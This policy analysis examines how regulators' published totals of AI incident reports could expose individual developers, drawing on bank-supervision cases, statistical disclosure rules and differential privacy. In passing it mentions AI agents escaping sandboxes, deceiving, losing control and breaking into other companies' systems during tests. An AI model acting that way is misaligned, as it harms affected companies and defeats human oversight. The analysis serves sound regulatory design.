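| All | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

The regulator has the whole table and publishes the last column, or perhaps only the total of 25. Outsiders know which six companies the law covers but not what each one reported. The numbers are deliberately uneven, as real ones probably would be. Company A's may be higher simply because it has the best monitoring.

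### Subtracting one's own reports

Each developer can subtract its own incidents from the published total. B subtracts its 5 from 25 and learns that its rivals reported 20 between them, so A reported at most 20. A reported 14, so this is a poor estimate, but it improves quickly when the regulator publishes more figures that look harmless.

| What the regulator publishes | The most incidents any one rival could have reported, as B calculates it |
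|---|---|
| 25 incidents | 20 |
| 25 incidents, from 5 developers | 17 |
| Both figures, for each type as well | 15 |

In the second row, B knows that its rivals' 20 incidents came from four companies. Each had at least one, so none had more than 20 − 3 = 17.

In the third row, B repeats this calculation for each type of incident. Four developers, including B, reported the 15 losses of control. Subtracting B's 3 leaves 12 from three rivals. Each of them reported at least one, so none reported more than 10. Four developers, again including B, reported the 7 deceptions. Subtracting B's 1 leaves 6 from three rivals, so none reported more than 4. Two rivals reported the two weight thefts, so each reported one. B reported the only physical harm. Any one rival could therefore have reported at most 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 incidents, one more than A's true number.

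The limit of 15 applies equally to all of B's rivals, even E, which reported only one incident, so this arithmetic doesn't tell B which rival is A. To identify the largest filer, B needs outside knowledge, such as which company runs the most agents or has admitted the most breakouts. In a small industry, B probably has that knowledge.

B is also the best placed of A's rivals to do this, because it is the second-largest filer and so removes the most from the total. With the figures in the second row, E could conclude only that no rival had more than 21. But if B, C and D shared their counts, they could subtract 10 incidents and attribute the other 15 to A, E and F, without any breakdown by type. If all three had published their counts, the public could do the same.

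A loses little from this, because its incident count is embarrassing but not dangerous. The thefts are more sensitive. If the regulator publishes "two thefts, from two developers", A and D each learn that exactly one other company had its weights stolen. The regulator might want them to learn this, because they might suspect the same thief and investigate together.

### Comparing two totals

Subtracting known firms' counts from a total takes inside knowledge and usually gives only an upper limit on another firm's count. Anyone can get an exact count by comparing two published totals that cover nearly the same firms, a method statisticians call differencing. If one regulator covers all six developers and reports 25 incidents, and another covers all of them except D and reports 23, then D had two. If both regulators publish totals by type, readers could also learn, for example, that D had one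 loss of control and one weight theft.

State laws could produce such a pair of totals through the federal exemption, which would let A drop out of California's total but not New York's. California would then report 11 incidents and New York 25, and anyone who knew that A had switched could subtract to find that A had 14.

In practice, the subtraction would be less accurate at first because the two states' totals won't cover the same events over the same period. These inconsistencies would make it harder for scientists to compare the states, but they would also protect A. If officials aligned their definitions and reporting years to make the figures more useful, they would also make the subtraction more accurate.

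Neither state would notice the problem by checking its own report, since 11 and 25 each look safe alone. Regulators would have to check their figures against each other's before publishing, and a foreign regulator with a similar list of companies would need to join in.

A single regulator can make the same mistake. Suppose E is the only one of the six with revenue below $500 million. If the regulator publishes 25 incidents for all frontier developers and 24 for large ones, readers can subtract to find that E reported one. The regulator can also expose a firm by correcting an earlier figure. If D files late and the regulator raises a preliminary total from 23 to 25, anyone who knows D was late can attribute the two added incidents to it. Statistical agencies watch for this when they revise tables. An appendix to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's paper describes checking final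 tables so that outsiders can't identify a respondent's data by comparing the preliminary and final versions.

### When a large firm joins the total

A change in the total can also reveal a firm's number. Suppose A hasn't yet trained a large enough model to be covered, and the other five developers report 11 incidents. The next year A joins them and the total is 25. A reader would guess that A had about 14, though the guess could be off by several if the other developers' numbers had also changed. The guess is most reliable when the newcomer's number is large compared with the usual yearly change in the others' total.

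The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, ran into this problem even though it insures deposits at thousands of banks. It keeps a confidential list of "problem banks", whose weaknesses it thinks threaten their survival. For decades it published only the number of banks on the list and their total assets.

In the first quarter of 2018, the number of banks on the FDIC's problem bank list fell from 95 to 92, while their total assets rose from $13.9 billion to $56.4 billion (FDIC, 2018). The average bank on the list had held about $146 million, so the $42.5 billion rise meant that at least one very large bank had joined.

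The FDIC published these figures on May 22. Five days later Calculated Risk (2018), in *May 2018*, an economics blog's update of its own unofficial list of problem banks, narrowed the candidates to one:

1. The number of banks had barely changed, so the rise probably came from a single bank with assets of $40 billion to $46 billion.
2. Six US banks were in that range.
3. Five of them had parent companies with publicly traded shares, which would have had to tell investors about the kind of enforcement action that a problem bank normally receives. The blog found no such announcement.
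4. The sixth had no ultimate parent in the United States and so could have stayed silent.

The blog didn't name the bank. On May 31 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* reported that it was Deutsche Bank's US unit. AFP, in an article carried by Business Recorder, also cited an anonymous source and noted that the rise in assets roughly matched the unit's size. A month later, in *June 2018*, Calculated Risk (2018) named the unit as Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas and gave its assets as $42.1 billion, about three-quarters of the published total.

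The journalists had sources, so they didn't need the arithmetic. It isn't clear whether the jump in assets prompted anyone to talk, and the FDIC never confirmed the name. But in less than a week, the blog had already eliminated every other candidate using only public information.

Deutsche Bank lost much more than a developer would lose if a rival estimated its incident count. The Federal Reserve, another bank regulator, had taken public action against the unit in May 2017, but the FDIC's judgment that the unit's survival was at risk was confidential. According to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank Hits Record Low as It Defends Troubled U.S. Unit*, the parent company's shares fell 7.2% that day, to their lowest close since at least 1992. The total wasn't the only cause, because the same reports revealed that the Federal Reserve had put the bank on its own list of troubled lenders, and the shares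 had been falling all year.

### Wrong guesses, and banks in the clear

It happened again at the end of 2021, when the number of problem banks fell from 46 to 44 while their assets rose from $50.6 billion to $170.2 billion. In *The Problem Bank Mystery*, bankregblog worked out that the newly added bank had assets of about $115 billion to $125 billion. It guessed that the bank was USAA Federal Savings Bank, which had assets of $117.4 billion and had paid several fines for poor compliance. The blog also considered MUFG Union Bank, which was under a regulator's order, but thought it slightly too big at $127 billion.

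People inferred the cause of the bank's trouble as well as its name. Banks in general had plenty of capital and few bad loans that year, so experts interviewed by Seay (2022) thought the bank's management was probably at fault.

A year later the total fell by $116.3 billion, according to Calculated Risk (2023), so a bank of about the same size had probably left the list. In the same quarter, U.S. Bancorp reported its purchase of MUFG Union Bank. The timing fits Union Bank at least as well as USAA, but it could be a coincidence, and neither guess has been officially confirmed. If a single bank caused the jump, people wrongly suspected at least one of these two.

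The published total also showed that some banks were not on the list. At the end of 2022, the FDIC's 39 problem banks had combined assets of $47.5 billion, so no bank larger than that could be among them. *The Three Large Banks that Blew Up This Year* (Martens and Martens, 2023) pointed out that this ruled out the large banks that collapsed the following spring. Silicon Valley Bank had assets of about $209 billion and Signature Bank about $110 billion, according to S&P Global (2023). Silicon Valley Bank failed ten days after the FDIC published its figures on February 28, 2023, so a depositor who had used them to work out that the bank was not on the list would have felt reassured shortly before it failed.

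### Why the FDIC stopped publishing the total

In February 2025 the FDIC stopped publishing the total assets of problem banks but kept publishing their number. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that the growth of the largest banks had made it "comparatively easier" to tell when one joined the list, and he feared that customers would rush to withdraw their money, according to The Edge Malaysia's *US bank profits climb as regulator adjusts 'problem bank' tracking* (2025). The FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2024* page also cites the risk of identifying the wrong bank, since a run on a misidentified bank would do just as much damage.

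Hill had another worry, which applies equally to AI regulators. Supervisors might hesitate to downgrade a large bank if they knew that the published total would jump. Likewise, a Cal OES official might be tempted to decide that a borderline case falls outside the legal definition if counting it would point to one company, which would make the published total wrong.

Richter (2025), in *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on "Problem Bank List"*, objected that the public had lost a useful warning that a big bank was in trouble. He also pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank's own financial statements, not the FDIC's list, set off the run that destroyed it. The list had 39 banks in the third quarter of 2026, the same number as at the end of 2022, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* (2026). Without total assets, readers can no longer tell whether those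 39 banks are all small or include a very large one.

The number of banks is much safer to publish than their assets because each bank adds exactly one to it, whatever its size. A count of incidents lacks this protection. In the example, A accounts for 14 of the 25 incidents, much as Deutsche Bank's unit accounted for most of the assets. The closest equivalent to the bank count that the FDIC kept is the number of developers that reported at least one incident, which is five. A's arrival could raise that number by at most one, but an assessor couldn't tell from it whether the five developers had 5 incidents or 500.

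Even this safer figure protects AI developers less than it protects banks, because there are far fewer developers. A count of 39 problem banks reveals little about any one of the 4,205 banks that the FDIC insures, but if a count covers five of six developers, each developer is probably in it.

### Incidents that readers already recognize

The UK's Government Analysis Function, which advises civil servants on statistics, warns that small counts in official records can make it easy to identify a person, household or business. The example contains such a count, a single case of physical harm. If newspapers have reported that one of B's models injured somebody, readers will immediately match that report to the published case. This is identity disclosure, but B loses almost nothing because readers already knew about the injury.

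Descriptions can identify a firm in the same way. If an annual report says that "an AI agent broke into another company's systems during testing", anyone who followed the news in 2026 will think of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. They could be wrong, because Anthropic's models also reached other companies' systems during tests. If the report added that hundreds of agents took part, OpenAI would be the only candidate. Again, the reader would mostly learn what OpenAI had already disclosed.

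When readers can link an incident to a firm, the damage comes from the other information the report attaches to that incident. If a regulator removed the names from the example table but still published one line for each developer, readers would know which line was B's because only one contains a case of physical harm. They would then learn from the rest of the line that B also had three losses of control and one deception, four incidents that might never have been in the news.

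One extra detail, such as the answer to the internal-use question on California's form, can have the same effect. If newspapers hadn't already reported that B was using the model internally, readers could have learned it from the entry "physical harm, internal use: 1".

An official can check for this by assuming that readers will recognize every publicized incident and asking what else they would learn from the report. With a few dozen incidents, that might take an afternoon. Allowing for people who know more than the press reported, such as former employees, testing partners and victims, is harder. For example, a company that suffered a break-in might recognize its own case from the month and the method. If the entry said that the developer had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, the company's lawyers could use this against the developer.

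### Zero, one and all

A figure that applies to every company reveals something about each of them, so readers don't need to match it to a particular one. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* defines attribute disclosure as attribution that is independent of identification, and a total of zero is the simplest example. If the regulator publishes "physical harm: 0", it reveals that A, B and every other company in the total had no such incident.

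A total of one reveals almost as much to the company that reported the incident. If B reported the incident counted in "physical harm: 1", it knows that none of its rivals reported any. If F reported no incidents, it can infer from "five of six developers reported an incident" that all of its rivals did. The other five learn less, because they can't tell which of their rivals reported none.

A statement about "all" incidents or firms can also reveal information about a single firm, though less obviously. Suppose the regulator writes that all 15 losses of control happened during internal use. A reader who knows from the news that C lost control of a model then learns that it happened during internal use. For risk assessments, "five of five rated the risk low" reveals every company's rating.

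Banning such statements would be a loss, because they are often the most useful. If every developer's best model could complete the simulated attack that researchers have proposed as a shared threshold, assessors would badly want to know. The regulator could argue that a fact true of the whole industry singles out no firm, and that outside testers could probably establish it anyway. That argument is much weaker for a shared failing, such as "no developer monitors all of its agents' activity", which could encourage a dishonest employee at any of the six firms.

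A published total can reveal that a firm reported no thefts. Companies are unlikely to complain about this, since it is usually good news, but it can help a criminal. Suppose a thief has stolen C's weights, newspapers have reported thefts at A and D, and the annual report shows two thefts. The thief can conclude that C hasn't reported the third theft, probably because it hasn't noticed. The thief would learn very little from California's current total, because it leaves out thefts that hurt nobody. If the Legislature widened the definition to cover every theft, the total would become more useful to both scientists and thieves.

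## Statistical offices' disclosure rules applied to a handful of developers

Statistical offices publish figures about businesses every month and can't consider how every rival, journalist or thief might use each one, so they test each table cell against a fixed rule and withhold or change the cells that fail. The US Census Bureau does this because Title 13 of the US Code forbids it to publish anything that lets readers identify a particular establishment's data, according to Sullivan's *An Overview of Disclosure Principles* (1992).

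Statistical offices' disclosure rules don't bind Cal OES, because it isn't a statistical office and California's law requires it only to produce "anonymized and aggregated" information. But the rules are the nearest thing to an accepted definition of those words. A company that wanted to keep a figure out of the annual report would probably cite them.

The main US manual is the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), better known as Working Paper 22. The committee has since replaced it with an online toolkit, so some agencies may no longer use the values listed in the report. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written by Linehan and Dineen for Ireland's statistics office, describes the same three rules: a minimum number of contributors, a limit on dominance, and the p percent rule.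 Statisticians call a cell that fails any of these rules "sensitive".

The US committee treats counts of firms differently from amounts that firms contribute. "Five developers reported an incident" is a count of firms, while "25 incidents" is an amount, because one developer could have reported 14 of them and another none. Amounts need stricter tests, since one firm can supply most of the total.

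Some offices publish counts of firms without a disclosure test. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, publishes the number of foreign affiliates that American companies have in each country. The committee's reason is that so much about businesses is already public. This doesn't apply to AI developers, because the public usually doesn't know which of them have reported an incident.

### A minimum number of contributors

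Under the threshold rule, an office publishes a cell only if a minimum number of firms, usually three, contributed to it. If only two contributed, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's, as developers A and D could with the two weight thefts in the invented data. With three contributors, each can work out only the sum of the other two figures.

Some offices set a higher minimum. In the committee's survey of US agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics required four contributors and the Bureau of Justice Statistics required ten. The Internal Revenue Service required three for statewide figures and ten for smaller areas. *Flexible Approach for Statistical Disclosure Control in Geospatial Data* (2024) also uses ten, for farm statistics on a map grid. If a square contains fewer than ten farms, the statistician enlarges the square and repeats the tests.

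In the invented data, five developers contributed to the total of 25, because F reported nothing. Four contributed to the count for loss of control, four to deception, two to weight theft and one to physical harm. A minimum of three contributors would remove the counts for weight theft and physical harm. A minimum of five would leave only the total, and a minimum of ten would stop California from publishing any number until ten companies had something to report.

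### A limit on dominance

A cell with one giant contributor and ten tiny ones passes the threshold rule easily. The dominance rule, also called the (n, k) rule, catches such cells. A cell fails if its n largest contributors supply more than k percent of the total:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k / 100) × T

T is the cell's total, x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ the next largest, and so on. When one firm supplies nearly all of a total, the total is a good estimate of that firm's figure.

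Most of the US agencies that disclosed their values looked only at the largest firm (n = 1) and set k between 50% and 80%. The National Center for Health Statistics used 60%. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology also gives an example with two limits, where a cell fails if the largest firm accounts for more than 75% of the cell's total or the two largest together account for more than 85%.

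Developer A reported 14 of the 25 incidents, or 56%. The regulator could publish the year's total if the limit on any one firm's share were 60%, but not if it were 50%. The same is true of the deceptions, where A's share is 57%. A also reported 9 of the 15 loss-of-control incidents, which is exactly 60%. The committee's description in words fails a cell at "k percent or more", while its formula fails only cells above k, so a regulator that copied the rule would have to choose between them.

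The dominance rule can also misclassify a cell's disclosure risk. Suppose the limit is 60% and three firms contribute 59, 40 and 1 to a cell of 100. The cell passes, yet the second firm can subtract its own 40 and conclude that the first contributed at most 60, one more than the truth. If instead one firm contributes 61 and 39 firms contribute 1 each, the cell fails, although a rival can subtract only its own 1 and conclude that the largest firm contributed at most 99.

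### The p percent rule

The committee prefers the p percent rule because it measures how closely a rival could estimate the largest firm's figure. The rival in the best position is the second-largest contributor, since it can subtract the most. A cell passes if

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p / 100) × x₁

In the example, B knows that its rivals reported 20 incidents. To find A's number, it must guess how many of those came from C, D, E and F, which together reported 6. Statisticians assume that B's guess could be wrong by as much as the true amount, so it could be anything from 0 to 12. B could therefore put A anywhere from 8 to 20, an error of up to 6 incidents. With p = 15, the regulator requires a possible error of at least 15% of A's 14 incidents, which is 2.1, so the total passes.

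| Cell | Total | Contributors | Largest firm's share | Total minus two largest | 15% of largest | p percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 25 | 5 | 56% | 6 | 2.1 | Passes |
| Loss of control | 15 | 4 | 60% | 3 | 1.35 | Passes |
| Deception | 7 | 4 | 57% | 2 | 0.6 | Passes |
| Weight theft | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.15 | Fails |
| Physical harm | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.15 | Fails |

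Offices usually keep their value of p secret, so 15 is only an assumption. The committee's comparison of the rules covers values from about 11% to 50%, so 15 is near the lenient end. At 50, the total (6 against a required 7) and loss of control (3 against 4.5) would fail, while deception would barely pass.

The committee advises agencies to announce which rule they use but not the rule's parameter value. Suppose a reader works out that a hidden cell lies between 80 and 120, and knows that the office protects its cells by exactly 20% on each side. The reader can then conclude that the hidden value is 100.

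The p percent rule suits amounts such as turnover better than small counts. When the largest contribution is 6 or less, 15% of it is less than 1, so a single incident from a third firm is enough for the cell to pass. For most categories of AI incident, the rule would therefore add no protection beyond the threshold of three, and a rival could still use a cell that passed to guess a company's count to within one incident.

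### Rivals who share or already know

The standard version of the rule covers one rival working alone. The committee also gives a version for coalitions, in which the office subtracts the figures of every firm that might pool its data. If B and C shared their counts, the total would still pass, since 25 − 14 − 5 − 3 = 3, which is more than 2.1. The loss-of-control count would fail because its remainder, 1, is less than 1.35. If D also shared its counts, the total would fail too, with a remainder of 1.

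Rivals may also know something before the regulator publishes anything. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) describes the pq rule, which accounts for this. A cell fails if rivals could estimate a contribution to within q percent before publication and to within p percent after it. The p percent rule is the special case where q is 100, meaning rivals start with almost no idea. If B could already estimate the other developers' combined figure to within 30%, its possible error would shrink from 6 incidents to 1.8, and the total would fail at p = 15.

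In an industry with half a dozen companies, a guess that close is quite plausible. To guard against it, a regulator would need a strict rule, and with so few firms, strict rules soon leave nothing to publish.

### Why a second cell has to go

Withholding a sensitive cell doesn't protect it if readers can subtract the other cells from the total. If the regulator hid only the number of weight thefts, anyone could calculate it as 25 − 15 − 7 − 1 = 2. Statisticians therefore hide at least one more cell, which they call complementary or secondary suppression. Statistics Netherlands describes the aim as making the risky cells ambiguous enough while hiding as little as possible.

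In the example, physical harm also fails, so the regulator hides both cells. Readers can work out that they add up to 3, but not how many were thefts. The regulator should also test this sum, because it has in effect published it. A, B and D contributed one incident each, so the sum passes the threshold rule and the p percent rule (1 against 0.15).

In a year with two thefts and no physical harm, the regulator would need to hide more than those two counts. They would add up to 2, so readers who knew that nobody had been hurt could work out the number of thefts. The regulator would probably have to hide the number of deceptions as well, even though that number passes the disclosure rules on its own.

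None of these tests accounts for information already in the news. If newspapers have reported the injury that B's model caused, a reader can subtract it from the hidden count of 3 and learn that the other two incidents were thefts.

Tables with both rows and columns lose many more of their cells. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology works through a fictitious table of four counties by four education levels, in which 6 of the 16 inner cells are sensitive. Hiding nine cells, with at least two in every row and column, does not protect them all, because a reader can add two of the rows and subtract two of the columns to find that one hidden cell is exactly 1. Hiding a different set of nine prevents this, but leaves only seven cells to publish. A table of California's four legal categories, split by whether the incident involved internal use, would have half as many cells and far smaller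 numbers, so hardly any of its cells could be published.

Large official series also lose data to suppression. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics hides over 60% of the more than 3.6 million cells in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025). Suppression protects the hidden cells only against readers who add, subtract and multiply by fixed numbers. It also keeps the bureau from publishing new analyses of the same data, because nobody can be sure what those analyses would reveal about the hidden cells.

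Cal OES would face a small version of that problem. If it hid the thefts in January, an official could undo the protection in June by telling a legislator how many developers had reported a security failure.

### The most serious incidents vanish first

A regulator that applied these rules to the invented numbers would publish the loss-of-control and deception counts and withhold the thefts and the injury. Real filings would probably produce a similar result, because under a three-contributor minimum the regulator can publish a category only if at least three developers had such an incident in the same period, and the worst incidents are likely to be the rarest.

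Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance per year of reporting a weight theft, and thefts at different companies are independent. The table shows how often the regulator could publish a nonzero number of thefts.

| Years pooled | Chance of at least one theft | Chance that three or more developers report one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 85% | 20% |
| 5 | 96% | 48% |

An annual report would have at least one theft to count in nearly half of all years, but the regulator could print the number in only about one year in sixty. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) applies its minimum of three only to cells that aren't zero. If an AI regulator did the same, the theft column would be almost entirely zeros and blanks. A reader who knew the rule could conclude that a blank meant one or two affected developers, unless the regulator had hidden that cell only to protect another.

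Statistical offices' disclosure rules always put the firm's secrecy first, because they protect figures on turnover and wages, where one missing cell rarely matters to public safety. But an international assessor would rather know about one theft than about fifteen sandbox escapes.

### Coarser figures that stay true

*The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) separates methods that change the values in a table from methods that only hide cells or recode them into broader groups. Recoding removes detail, but the published figures remain correct, which matters when scientists want to cite them.

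The simplest recoding is to merge categories. Statistics Denmark's *Statistical disclosure control and tabular data* shows this with a table of musical instruments in which one respondent accounts for all the pianos in one region. Merging pianos with organs would bring that region's cell to nine respondents. In the AI example, merging theft and physical harm gives an "other" cell of 3 from three developers, which passes the threshold and p percent rules.

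The merged cell would fail if any one of the three incidents hadn't happened. It is also nearly useless to an assessor, who can't tell from "other: 3" whether anyone stole a model or anyone was hurt. Merging mainly makes the table tidier, because readers could already have worked out that the two hidden cells add up to 3.

If the regulator merges categories, it should keep the same groups every year. If it later splits a group and revises the earlier figures to match, readers can compare the two versions and recover the hidden figures.

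Pooling several years preserves the categories. In the calculation above, a three-year window raises the chance of publishing a theft count from under 2% to 20%, and a five-year window raises it to 48%. But a five-year total is a poor guide to a technology that changes so quickly. AISI's estimate of how fast hacking skills were improving went out of date within months. Even a three-year total could include incidents involving models that no longer exist.

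Totals for overlapping periods can also reveal a single year's figure. If the regulator publishes the number of thefts for 2027 to 2029 and then for 2028 to 2030, the second total minus the first equals the number in 2030 minus the number in 2027. Anyone who knows there were no thefts in 2027 can then work out the exact number for 2030. The periods shouldn't overlap, so the public would get a new figure only every three or five years.

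Publishing bands instead of exact counts works better for the invented data. The regulator could publish the exact total of 25 and give each type as a range:

- loss of control: 10 to 19
- deception: 5 to 9
- weight theft: 1 to 4
- physical harm: 1 to 4

Readers can't narrow the theft or injury bands by subtraction, because the other two bands are too wide. B can no longer conclude that it had the only injury. The thief who stole C's weights can't tell whether C has reported the theft, since a band of 1 to 4 fits either two or three thefts. Assessors still learn that at least one theft happened.

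Bands must be wide enough to protect firms. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives the example of the Social Security Administration, which won't publish a table that lets readers place somebody's monthly benefit within a $50 range. In one rejected table, both beneficiaries in a county fell in the $40 to $59 column. A band of "1 to 2" thefts would protect a firm about as little.

Bands can hide trends. A rise from 10 losses of control to 19 would leave the published band unchanged, while a rise from 19 to 20 would move it up. With totals this small, even a rise from 10 to 19 in a single year could be chance, so the bands mostly hide changes that an assessor couldn't rely on anyway. Over longer periods, they hide more useful information. Totals of 10, 13, 16 and 19 over four years would all fall in the same band, although together they are fairly good evidence of an increase.

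### Delay and consent

Delay doesn't help a cell pass any of the three rules, because a cell that counts a theft at one company still covers only one company ten years later. But it reduces the harm when readers identify the company. US agencies take this into account when they decide whether to release individual records with the names removed. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology lists the age of the data among the factors reviewers consider, along with how sensitive the data are and which outside files an attacker could match them to.

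An AI regulator could publish the total and the safe categories every year and release the hidden cells after, say, three years. By then the developer should have repaired the flaw, and the stolen model may be obsolete. The delayed figures would help check whether earlier warnings had been right, but they would come too late to assess current risk. Companies would also have to accept from the start that the cells would stay hidden for only three years.

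The quickest way to publish a sensitive cell is to get written permission from the firms in it. Several US agencies, including the Census Bureau and the EIA, do this for some surveys and call the permission a waiver. The committee thinks waivers are most useful in small surveys where only a few cells fail, which describes the AI case well.

The regulator must ask permission from every firm whose figure would be revealed, which may include firms outside the cell. In the example, A and D could agree to publish the two thefts. But readers could then calculate the number of physical harm cases (25 − 15 − 7 − 2 = 1), so the regulator would need B's permission as well. If B refused, the thefts would have to stay hidden too. B might not mind, since newspapers have already reported its case. D has much more reason to refuse, because nobody outside knows about its theft.

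Refusing a waiver can reveal an incident if the refusal becomes known, because only a company with an incident has anything to refuse. The regulator could avoid this by asking every developer for a waiver at registration, before any incident has happened. A refusal at that point would show only that the developer was cautious.

### Official series about very few firms

At least one statistical agency, the EIA, doesn't apply disclosure rules to certain energy supply data that it collects from a small number of companies, a few of them very large. It judged that hiding every sensitive cell would seriously reduce the value of the figures to the public.

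Before the US Energy Information Administration publishes statistics that could reveal a company's data, it announces the proposed policy in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and invites comments, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. If it adopts the policy, it tells companies when it asks for their data that some published statistics may come from fewer than three respondents, and that a knowledgeable person may be able to estimate what a particular company reported.

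New York's new office could use its rulemaking power in much the same way. It would still have to explain how a total from two companies counts as "anonymized", and reporting might suffer more than in the energy industry. A refinery can't easily avoid knowing how much fuel it produced, but a developer that expects to be exposed can search less thoroughly for incidents.

The Federal Reserve publishes figures on a group almost as small as the frontier developers. Its *Supervisory Developments*, updated in June 2026, reports that the eight US banks classed as globally systemically important had 121 outstanding supervisory findings at the end of 2025. A finding is a problem that examiners have told a bank to fix. The eight banks, all named in a footnote, are the ones that the Federal Reserve thinks pose the greatest risk to the US economy and financial system. Another 16 large US banks had 162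 findings, and 17 large foreign ones had 174.

The Federal Reserve therefore discloses which banks are in the group but not how the findings divide among them. A reader can calculate that the eight banks averaged about 15 findings, compared with about 10 at the other large US banks, but can't tell whether one bank accounts for half of the group's 121 findings. Only the Federal Reserve knows whether that total would pass a dominance rule.

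The Federal Reserve treats its ratings of the banks more carefully. It keeps each bank's rating confidential and publishes only the percentage of all large institutions that it considers "well-managed". It counted 41 large institutions at year-end, a much safer pool than eight. The year-end figures were also more than five months old when the June report came out.

Even so, outsiders inferred from the Federal Reserve's totals which kind of deficiency was probably most common, though it hadn't said so. In November 2024 it reported that about two-thirds of large domestic institutions had at least one deficient rating, which generally prevents a bank from making acquisitions. Most institutions met expectations on capital and liquidity, two of the three things the Federal Reserve rates. People widely assumed that most of the deficiencies concerned the third, governance and controls, according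 to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A blog had once used a similar process of elimination to narrow down the identity of a bank on the FDIC's list, but this inference pointed to no particular bank.

An AI regulator could copy the basic design of the banking series by naming the companies that file and publishing one total for all of them, never broken down by firm. This would suit a broad category such as sandbox escapes, because most developers probably have some and readers could infer little about any one developer from the total. It would protect a company much less when the total is a single theft. The banking series also depends less on companies' candor, because examiners write the findings themselves.

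On January 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve revised its definition of "well-managed," and the share of large institutions that qualified went up. It published the December 31 and January 31 percentages side by side and explained the revision. Without that explanation, a reader could have concluded that large banks had become better run within a month.

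## Random noise and encrypted pooling

Two methods might let a statistical office publish some figures it would otherwise withhold. Differential privacy adds a random amount to a figure before publication, so that readers can't tell how much any one firm contributed, but it works poorly when only a few firms contribute. Secure multi-party computation lets companies calculate a joint total without showing their own numbers to anyone, including the regulator, though the published total can still reveal information about those numbers.

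### What differential privacy promises

A statistical office that withholds a sensitive cell has to guess what rivals already know. Differential privacy avoids the guess. It compares two versions of the data that are identical except that one leaves out a single contributor, and requires any published result to be almost as likely under one as under the other. In symbols, a publishing method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two such data sets D and D′ and any set of possible results S,

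P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At an epsilon of 0.1, they can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1. At 1 the limit is about 2.7, and at 14 it is about 1.2 million.

Suppose a rival thinks developer A is equally likely to have reported 14 incidents or none. After reading a figure published at epsilon 1, the rival can't reasonably be more than 73% sure of either, even if it knows every other firm's number. At epsilon 14, it could be more than 99.9999% sure.

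The usual way to meet the definition for a total is the Laplace mechanism. The regulator draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides, and adds it to the true figure. The size of the noise depends on the distribution's scale:

scale = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one contributor could change the figure. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the scale.

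The regulator can announce epsilon without weakening the protection, whereas announcing p in the p percent rule would weaken it. Nothing a reader later does to the published figure can weaken the protection either.

Choosing epsilon is harder, because there is no agreed standard for a safe value. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the Census Bureau and large technology companies use differential privacy successfully, but warns that the lack of standards makes it harder to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on judging claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor might make in saying that its product makes re-identification impossible. A regulator could truthfully call even a figure published at epsilon 14 "differentially private", so an assessor should ask for the epsilon and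 exactly what the noise hides.

### Adding noise to the six developers' total

In the invented data, six developers report 25 incidents, 14 of them from A. To hide everything a firm reported, the regulator must first limit how much one firm can add to the total, because otherwise no amount of noise would be enough. Suppose it counts at most 20 incidents from each firm. It must choose this cap without looking at the filings, since a cap fitted to the largest firm would reveal something about that firm.

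With a cap of 20 and an epsilon of 1, the noise has a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of about 28, which is more than the total itself. The published figure would be within 10 of the true total only 39% of the time and would be negative about one year in seven. Breaking the total down by type would be worse, because all 20 of a firm's incidents could be of one type. The regulator would therefore have to add noise of scale 20 to each of the four counts, including the count of two weight thefts.

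A lower cap reduces the noise but distorts the figure.

| What the regulator counts | True figure | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 incidents per firm | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Up to 5 incidents per firm | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Whether a firm reported anything | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |

The last row, the number of developers that reported at least one incident, is the only one of the three that stays reasonably accurate after noise is added. It is within 1 of the true count 63% of the time. Even so, an assessor could have guessed that between four and six of the six developers had reported an incident.

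Alternatively, the regulator could add only enough noise to hide a single incident. One incident changes the total by 1, so a scale of 1 suffices, and the published total would fall between 22 and 28 about 95% of the time. This would do little to hide A's 14 incidents. Epsilon grows in proportion to the number of incidents being hidden, so A's record is protected only at epsilon 14. A rival that knew the other firms' 11 incidents and had to decide whether A reported 14 or none would be wrong about once in 2,200 attempts, compared with 35% of the time under the noise that hides a whole firm.

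The firm with the most incidents would get the least protection. E, with a single incident, would keep the full protection of epsilon 1, and D would have epsilon 2.

Single-incident noise can also mislead readers about the rarest and most serious events. If the regulator rounds the noisy number of model weight thefts to a whole number and replaces negative results with zero, it would report at least one theft about 30% of the time in a year without any. In a year with two, it would report none about 11% of the time. Errors of that size are negligible in the large totals that a wage office publishes, but a legislature that reads about one weight theft will want to know whether it happened.

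### Why more firms help and more years hardly do

The amount of noise depends on the most that one firm can contribute, so it doesn't grow as firms join. If there were 60 developers with similar records, the total would be about 250 and the standard deviation would still be 28, or 11% of the total. With 600 developers, the standard deviation would be about 1% of the total, which is why the method suits censuses.

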